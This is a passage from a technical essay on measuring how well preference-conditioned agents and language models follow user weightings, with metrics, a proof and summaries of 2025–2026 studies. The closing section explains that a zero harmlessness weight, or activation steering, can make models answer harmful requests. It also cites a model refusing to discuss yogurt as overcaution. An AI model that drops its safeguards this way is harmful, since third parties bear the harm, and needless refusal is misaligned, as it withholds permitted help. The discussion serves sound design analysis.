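| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation, speed | 0.94 | −0.94 | Undefined |

Hypervolume takes no account of which preference produced which return vector, so swapping the weights leaves it unchanged.

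Expected utility has the same flaw in its common form, which gives each test preference w the best return vector J anywhere in the agent's set:

E[max w · J]

This assumes that the user always gets the most suitable policy. If we calculate the score from the return vector that the agent actually produces under w, we can detect the swapped robot, because its score falls to 4. But the robot that always cruises still gets 6, or 90 per cent of the working robot's score. Even the corrected version measures how much users benefit on average rather than how well the robot responds to them.

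*Cosine similarity* is 1 when the return vector is proportional to the weights and 0 when they are perpendicular. If returns and weights are never negative, the score can't be negative either, so an unresponsive robot can easily reach 0.88. The score also doesn't show the direction of an error. At equal weights, sprint and crawl both score 0.86, although one favours speed and the other battery.

Maximising a weighted sum does not by itself make an agent's returns proportional to the weights, but a designer can make proportional returns the goal. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, train a policy to stay within a region of the Pareto front that matches the preference. They report significantly better control than earlier methods, with up to six objectives.

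de las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend *rank correlation*, calculated separately for each objective. They test the agent at many preferences, rank the weights on one objective from lowest to highest, rank the returns on that objective in the same way, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = cov(R(w), R(J)) / (σ_R(w) σ_R(J))

A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means it always brings a lower one. The working robot scores 0.94 rather than 1 because it has only three driving styles, so many weights produce the same speed.

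### When the agent that ignores the preference scores higher

de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested these measures on Tetris, a version of Snake with many competing snakes, and a battle game between two teams of five. They compared three agents, all based on Proximal Policy Optimization. One trained on a single reward. Another trained on randomly weighted rewards but never saw the weights. The third received the weights as an input, so it was the only one that a user could steer. They trained 30 copies of each agent and tested the best at 30 evenly spaced preferences.

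| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Single reward | 0.127 | 5.68 | 0.651 |
| Tetris | Hidden weights | 0.118 | 5.71 | 0.646 |
| Tetris | Conditioned | 0.428 | 5.82 | 0.716 |
| Snake | Single reward | 1.168 | 1.99 | 0.783 |
| Snake | Hidden weights | 0.310 | 1.76 | 0.760 |
| Snake | Conditioned | 1.021 | 1.97 | 0.783 |
| Team battle | Single reward | 1.330 | 2.31 | 0.788 |
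| Team battle | Hidden weights | 0.345 | 1.65 | 0.764 |
| Team battle | Conditioned | 0.365 | 1.69 | 0.848 |

The single-reward agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games, although it ignored the preference. In the team battle, its hypervolume was close to the maximum. Returns ran from 0 to 1 on each objective and the reference point was −0.1, so the maximum was 1.1³, or about 1.331. The agent therefore came close to the best observed result on all three objectives at once.

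Those scores are correct, since a player with a linear preference would, on average, get more from this agent than from the conditioned one, but they are not evidence that the agent responds to the player. Another standard measure is the average squared gap between neighbouring return vectors, where smaller gaps count as better. The conditioned agent scored worst on it in every game, although it was the only agent that could be steered.

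The rank correlations give a more detailed picture of the conditioned agent:

| Game | Objective | Reward per event | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | Up to 1 | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | −1 per collision | 0.959 |
| Snake | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eat other snakes' remains | 0.01 | −0.655 |
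| Team battle | Gain experience | 0.0017 | 0.737 |
| Team battle | Stay alive | −1 per death | 0.520 |
| Team battle | Destroy towers | 4.53 | 0.056 |

All of these values are statistically significant except those for food and towers. In Tetris, the agent responded well on every objective. When the researchers moved all the weight to rotation halfway through a game, the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often. In Snake, however, the agent ate fewer remains when the weight on eating them was higher.

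de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design. The units may be to blame. With a weight of 0.8 on remains and 0.1 on each other objective, eating remains is worth 0.008, eating food is worth 0.01, and a collision costs 0.1. The main effect of raising the weight on remains may therefore be to make the snake less careful, and a snake that keeps crashing has less time to eat. In Tetris and Snake, the correlations are in the same order as the reward sizes, but the team battle doesn't follow this pattern.

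Averaging over objectives would hide the problem. The Snake agent responds strongly to one weight and backwards to another, but its three correlations average 0.05, which suggests that it barely responds at all. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports this kind of average as an ordering score, which rescales rank correlations to run from 0 to 1. Snake would score 0.52 on that scale.

### What an optimal agent would do

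To judge these correlations, we need to know what a perfect agent would score. Let α be the weight on one objective, and let the remaining weights share 1 − α in fixed proportions. If a policy's return is x on that objective and its average return on the others, weighted in those proportions, is y, then its score is αx + (1 − α)y.

Suppose the agent achieves (x, y) at weight α and (x′, y′) at a higher weight β. If each result is optimal at its own weight, then

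αx + (1 − α)y ≥ αx′ + (1 − α)y′

βx′ + (1 − β)y′ ≥ βx + (1 − β)y

Multiply the upper line by 1 − β and the lower line by 1 − α, then add them. The terms in y and y′ cancel, leaving

(β − α)(x′ − x) ≥ 0

Since β is larger than α, x′ can't be smaller than x. An objective's return therefore never falls as its weight rises, provided the other weights keep the same ratios to one another.

The proof holds for any shape of Pareto front and for both deterministic and random policies. It also gives a test that doesn't require knowing the best possible policy. If the return falls by more than chance would explain, the agent would do better at one of the two weights by acting as if it had received the other.

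The condition on ratios always holds with two objectives, because there is only one other weight, but it can fail with three. Suppose the delivery robot also has a score for quietness, and its two driving styles have returns of (5, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) for speed, battery and quietness. With weights of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the first style is better, with a weighted return of 8 against 1. With weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the second is better, with 6 against 2.5. The weight on speed has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, but the speed return has fallen from 5 to 0, even though both choices are optimal.

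A correlation below 1 across all preferences can therefore occur without any failure, but a strongly negative one is harder to explain that way. If the test preferences cover the whole range evenly, each weight on speed comes with the same mixture of ratios between the other two weights. With any one of those ratios held fixed, a perfect agent's speed can't fall as the weight on speed rises. Its average speed therefore can't fall either, so the correlation can't be negative. Thirty preferences only approximate an even spread, but that is unlikely to explain −0.655. In Snake, however, changing the weights may also change how the other snakes behave, whereas the proof assumes a fixed environment.

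The result also weakens if part of the score lies outside the preference. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), for example, scores language models with the usual penalty for departing from the original model. Repeating the argument with a fixed term shows only that

x′ − y′ ≥ x − y

Raising the weight on an objective can't lower its return relative to the others, but it can lower the return itself. Suppose the original model scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a retrained version scores 3 and 6 but incurs a penalty of 3.5. With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the retrained version has the higher total, 1.3 to 0.8. With the weights swapped, the original has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.7, so raising the weight on helpfulness lowers its score from 3 to 2. The reversals that Karouzos and Aletras counted for LambdaMix would need to be checked for this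 effect before anyone treated them as errors.

### Direction, amount and side effects in language models

Users of language models more often ask for a particular result, such as simpler text, than for a weighting of rewards. We can then measure whether the model changed the text by the right amount and whether it changed anything else. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) did this for a rewriting task in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas instead of another model's judgement.

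Let z₀ be the scores of the original text, z* the scores the user wants, and ẑ the scores of the rewrite. The *steering error* is the distance between ẑ and z*. Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts:

- *Miscalibration* is the part of the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- *Side effects* are the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

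Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.6 for formality. It has made half the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. It has also raised formality by 0.3 while moving a total distance of 0.36, so side effects are 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.83.

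The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals. Each goal specified changes to three of the four scores, using words such as "slightly" or "much". The researchers sampled goals evenly so that unusual requests, such as making a text shorter but more formal, counted as much as common ones.

GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, compared with 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.770 for choosing target scores at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects barely improved, and even the best model's median was 0.718. More detailed prompts improved calibration more than they reduced side effects.

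Some of the side effects came from patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reduce steering error in Llama-3.1-8B, with difficulty and formality as the only goals. The table gives mean scores on new texts.

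| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's score for side effects is low partly because it copied the original text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases. Training stopped the copying and greatly improved calibration. After training, side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 on requests in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues conclude that training made the two goals more independent because the gap between these scores shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, but it shrank mainly because side effects on the easier requests increased.

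### Models tested in 2026

Newer models usually move in the requested direction. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, on dilemmas such as security against privacy. For each of ten values, it compared answers written from the point of view of a supporter, a neutral party and an opponent. Support for the value decreased in that order in 93 of the 100 model-value pairs, and four more had ties. This is strong evidence that models can argue for a stated priority, but it doesn't show that they would act on it.

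The size of the change is less reliable. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash by asking for passages at five reading levels. Only 21 to 32 per cent of the passages fell within the requested band. All three models made the easy passages too easy, by about two or three school grades, and the hardest ones too hard, by about nine to twelve. The centres of the easiest and hardest bands were ten grades apart, but the models' passages spanned more than 20 grades. These are small, fast models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

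A correction loop outside the model fixed most of these errors. Ordinary code measured each passage, asked the model for small edits, and rejected any edit that removed too many names, numbers or keywords. 92 to 99 per cent of passages then reached the right band, usually after one or two rounds. Zhou and colleagues note that the loop adjusts the same readability score they use to judge success, so human readers might find the passages less well matched to the level.

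Correlation can be high despite errors of this kind. *FATE-5* (2026), which sets the personality traits a model expresses, reports strong correlations between requested and measured levels for ordinary prompting in several settings. But prompting's typical error was 18.0 to 25.4 points, compared with 28.9 with no control. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) instead measures the slope of perceived intensity against requested intensity, which should be 1 if each extra point requested adds one point perceived. With its sliders, the slope differed from 1 by 0.40 on average, which was closer than with numbers written in the prompt.

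*Activation steering* changes the signals inside the network instead of the prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three older open models and found prompting more reliable overall than steering. The difference was largest for precise requests, such as using a particular word. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined 67 behaviours and found uneven side effects. In some cases, strengthening behaviour A also strengthened B, but strengthening B weakened A. These effects could be forecast before steering the model.

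### Where to combine the objectives

How well a robot follows the preference it is given may depend on the stage at which training combines the objectives. Ambadkar and colleagues found that their algorithm did better when it weighted the objectives late. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated humanoids with five style objectives, including energy use, arm swing and smoothness. A separate reward for walking as instructed had a fixed weight that the user couldn't change.

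They combined the weighted objectives in the reward, in the advantage, or in the loss after clipping. They also tried PCGrad, which removes conflicts between gradients. To test each policy, they raised one style weight from 0.05 to 0.95 while keeping the ratios of the other style weights fixed. *Responsiveness* is the average slope of the return for the objective whose weight was raised, and *leakage* is the average size of the slopes for the other four. *Selectivity* is responsiveness divided by leakage.

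| Training software | Where combined | Hypervolume | Responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions | Loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions | PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit | Reward | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.870 |
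| MimicKit | Advantage | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit | Loss | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.858 |

Combining early gave a much wider range of behaviour in ProtoMotions but a somewhat narrower one in MimicKit. Combining later reduced leakage in both. In a driving simulator, combining in the advantage gave the best responsiveness but also the most leakage. Because the results differ between systems, designers should test the choice on their own.

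The later methods look less attractive in ProtoMotions because their robots followed the walking instructions only about half as well, even though the task had the same weight in every method. Their leakage may be lower partly because these robots had learned to do less of everything.

Some leakage is also unavoidable when objectives conflict. As the weight on speed rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the working delivery robot gains 6 points of speed and loses 6 points of battery. Its selectivity is exactly 1, and none of its policies could improve on that.

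With evenly spaced weights, responsiveness also misses any reversal in the middle of the range, because the average slope depends only on the two ends. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the proportion of pairs of weights for which the higher weight produced the higher return. In ProtoMotions, this proportion averaged 0.81 when they combined the objectives in the advantage, but it was only 0.53 for smoothness, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

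### Keeping part of the reward out of the user's hands

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, make a similar division between what the user can change and what stays fixed. Their humanoid has a critic for each objective and another for the task. Training combines the resulting advantages as

A = λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + A_task

The user chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which sum to 1, but the task term always has a weight of 1. When the robot has to get up after a fall, the user can trade energy use against resistance to pushes but can't remove the reward for getting up.

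| Weight on resisting pushes | Energy used, joules | Stayed standing after strong pushes, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 463 | 62.2 |
| 0.25 | 481 | 68.0 |
| 0.5 | 518 | 75.7 |
| 0.75 | 583 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 666 | 96.6 |

The robot followed the preference closely, which is why the lowest setting could be dangerous. If a user cares only about energy, the robot falls over after more than a third of strong pushes. The fixed term protects only what the designers included in it, and they left stability to the user's preference.

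If a factory needed the robot to stay standing at least 90 per cent of the time, the designer could limit the weight on resisting pushes to between 0.75 and 1. A simple way to do this is to convert the user's setting u, from 0 to 1, into

λ = m + (1 − m)u

where m is the minimum weight. The designer has to choose m by looking at behaviour. For the delivery robot, a minimum weight of 0.3 on battery would still allow sprint, but a minimum of 0.35 would rule it out. A constraint on the outcome itself would be more direct, though it would still need a reliable measure of the outcome.

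### Should users be able to turn harmlessness down to zero?

The usual set-up for language models has no such minimum. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* uses the standard definition of a preference, which allows a weight of zero on any objective, including harmlessness. LambdaMix's training includes that case, and MAESTRO's main dataset consists mostly of harmful requests. When harmlessness has zero weight, training rewards a model for answering those requests helpfully. A user can get such answers more reliably from a model that follows its preference input more closely.

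A designer can restrict the preferences used in training, the settings offered to users, or both. If the designer restricts only the settings, anyone who can run the model without the interface can still get the excluded behaviour. Restricting training as well should make that behaviour harder to get, since agents often do badly on preferences far from those they trained on. But this is weak protection, because MAESTRO's model partly generalised to a pair of objectives it had never trained on. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which changes a model's priorities by activation steering, warns that the same technique can weaken safeguards. It says its own reversals of priorities are for research and are not recommendations for deployment.

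The case for wide user control starts with people wanting different things. He and colleagues point out that one person may want empathy in one conversation and efficiency in another. If users can't choose, developers choose for them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) argues that system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model, present the developers' value judgements as if they were objective constraints. Developers can also change these instructions at any time, as xAI did several times in one week with its Grok model. A visible weight would at least show users that there was a choice. Putting more weight on harmlessness also isn't always safer, as MAESTRO's refusal to discuss yogurt showed.

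The case for fixed limits is strongest when someone other than the user could be harmed. A user who makes replies too blunt can change the setting, but a person harmed by a dangerous answer had no say in the weights. Limits also protect users from their own mistakes, because a small change in a weight can cause a large change in behaviour, and changing one behaviour can unintentionally alter others. Zhang and colleagues found that some values in current models are already harder to redirect than others, and suggest that this may help under hostile prompts.

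These arguments mostly concern different objectives. Users can reasonably have the full range for length, tone or humour, where a bad choice mostly affects them. The case for a minimum is much stronger for harmlessness. Developers could answer part of the objection about hidden value judgements by publishing the minimum and the model's measured behaviour at that setting.
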